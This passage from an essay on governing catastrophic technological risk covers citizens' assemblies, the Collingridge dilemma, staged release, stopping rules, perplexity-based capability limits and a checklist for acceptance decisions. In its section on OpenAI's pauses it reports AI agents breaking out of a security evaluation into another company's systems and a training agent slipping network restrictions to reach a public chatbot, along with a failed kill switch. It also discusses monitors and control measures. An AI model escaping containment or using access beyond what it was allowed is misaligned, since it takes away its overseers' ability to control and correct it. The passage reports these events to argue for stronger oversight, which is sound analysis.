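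Another reply is that the public is poor at judging small probabilities, as the experiments with electric shocks suggest. Deliberation may help, since members of a citizens' assembly spend days questioning experts before they answer. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery for a global assembly on climate change, although its members had no power to make anyone follow their advice. No method of selection can include future people, but a sample of the world's population would at least include those who face the microbe's risk without getting its food.

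Cremer and Kemp seem right about the limit, but less persuasive if they also mean the estimate. Everyone exposed to a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction should have a say in how many lives justify it, but voting can't settle whether the microbe's chance of causing extinction really is 1 in 100,000. The two questions can't be separated completely, because experts choose what to include in the estimate, so the public also needs to see their assumptions.

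### The Collingridge dilemma

Whoever decides also has to choose when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to see what needs controlling. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*.

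Chlorofluorocarbons show how a technology can become harder to stop before its dangers are known. In 1930, any government could have stopped them at little expense, but none had a reason to. By 1974, when research suggested that they could damage the ozone layer, a large industry had grown up around them.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies they can correct later, and to avoid becoming dependent on them too quickly. The microbe is a bad candidate on both counts. It copies itself, which makes it hard to remove, and after ten years hundreds of millions of people might rely on the larger harvests, so removing it could cause a famine even if the method worked perfectly. Cooling the planet with reflective particles creates a similar dependence.

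The dilemma has exceptions. Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere three years before anyone had one to test, and the physicists could investigate at almost no cost. If a danger would leave no survivors, looking for it is useful only at the early stage, so a regulator has to spend more on the search then than the evidence so far would seem to justify.

### Releasing in stages

A regulator can ease the dilemma by allowing a technology to be released in steps. The microbe could go from a sealed greenhouse to a fenced plot, then to one island, with a decision before each step. Genetic engineers did something similar. In 1974 they voluntarily paused some experiments, and they later agreed to contain more dangerous work more strictly. They relaxed the rules as evidence built up.

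Staging is good at revealing common failures but can't establish that a rare one is rare enough. After n trials without a disaster, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance per trial is below about 3 in n. At that level of confidence, it takes about 300 clean trials to show that the risk is under 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to show that it is under 1 in 100,000. Staging also fails if the technology spreads before testing is finished, as when the wind carries a microbe off the island where it is being tested.

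Each stage therefore needs a *stopping rule*, written in advance, that specifies what would halt the work, who can give the order and how fast it must take effect. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* similarly advises AI developers to set risk thresholds beforehand and be prepared to pause if the promised safeguards are missing.

The rule also has to work faster than the danger grows. If the microbe doubles its territory every month and inspectors visit every six months, it could cover 64 times as much area by the time anyone notices. A team could add a gene that kills the microbe on command, but mutations can disable such genes, so the regulator shouldn't rely on one.

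### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also published a stopping rule. Automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff have another 30 minutes to show that the most serious alerts are false alarms. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, because staff don't have to show that the danger is real before they stop. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

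On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had written a safety argument for the run, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The regulator's formula accounted for the chance that a safety argument is flawed, as this one was. One failure is weak evidence of how often such arguments fail, but it hardly supports a figure as low as 1 in 1,000.

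OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the pause to the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming the repair and testing the system further. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had also failed.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained in November that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a written safety argument, or *safety case*, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Removing internet access is a better response than repairing the one gap, because it also protects against gaps nobody has found. Being able to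 halt output within 35 seconds matters less than it seems to, because under the August rule an hour could pass before anyone gave the order.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that full safety cases are still an aspiration, and that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new abilities emerge at each level.

OpenAI showed that a leading developer can stop, despite real losses, and say publicly what went wrong. But it also wrote the rule, judged whether it had met its own conditions and decided to restart, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. The pause didn't bind OpenAI's competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety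 standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause.

Governments have been slow to take over the decision. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks them to strengthen public testing of models before release and to help slow frontier AI development. Britain's AI Security Institute accepts that AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, but it writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

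### Agreed limits on capability

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests measuring this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A model that typically gives the word that comes next a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's results even though they would help its competitors.

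A great advantage of this kind of limit over a risk limit is that nobody has to estimate the probability of catastrophe to apply it. But it leaves open which level of perplexity is dangerous, and no one has a theory for determining it.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan expects that developers would respond to a limit on the first stage by doing more reinforcement learning.

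OpenAI's graph supports this objection. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Ivanov estimates from publicly available models, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, that abilities still grow about half as fast when perplexity stays the same, so a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' models. Even so, halving the speed would give safety researchers more time, and developers could add a second limit based on tests of what the finished model can do.

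The companies disagree about which measure to use, but both accept that some limit would be useful. Neither proposal yet covers who outside the companies would check the figures or what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit.

### A checklist for acceptance decisions

A decision can fail these questions even if no harm follows.

1. Does the estimate have a clear unit, and does it allow for a flawed safety argument and for unlisted dangers?
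2. Did somebody set the limit before seeing the estimate?
3. Is the total risk still acceptable when combined with similar decisions and their interactions?
4. Could a safer technology, or a later release, bring most of the same benefit?
5. What do the people exposed to the risk get in return, and who spoke for those who had no say?
6. Did qualified people with nothing to gain try to prove the safety argument wrong?
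7. Can somebody outside the organisation refuse permission?
8. What would stop the project, who can give the order, and would it take effect before the harm spread?
9. Are the reasons on record, so that others can check them later?
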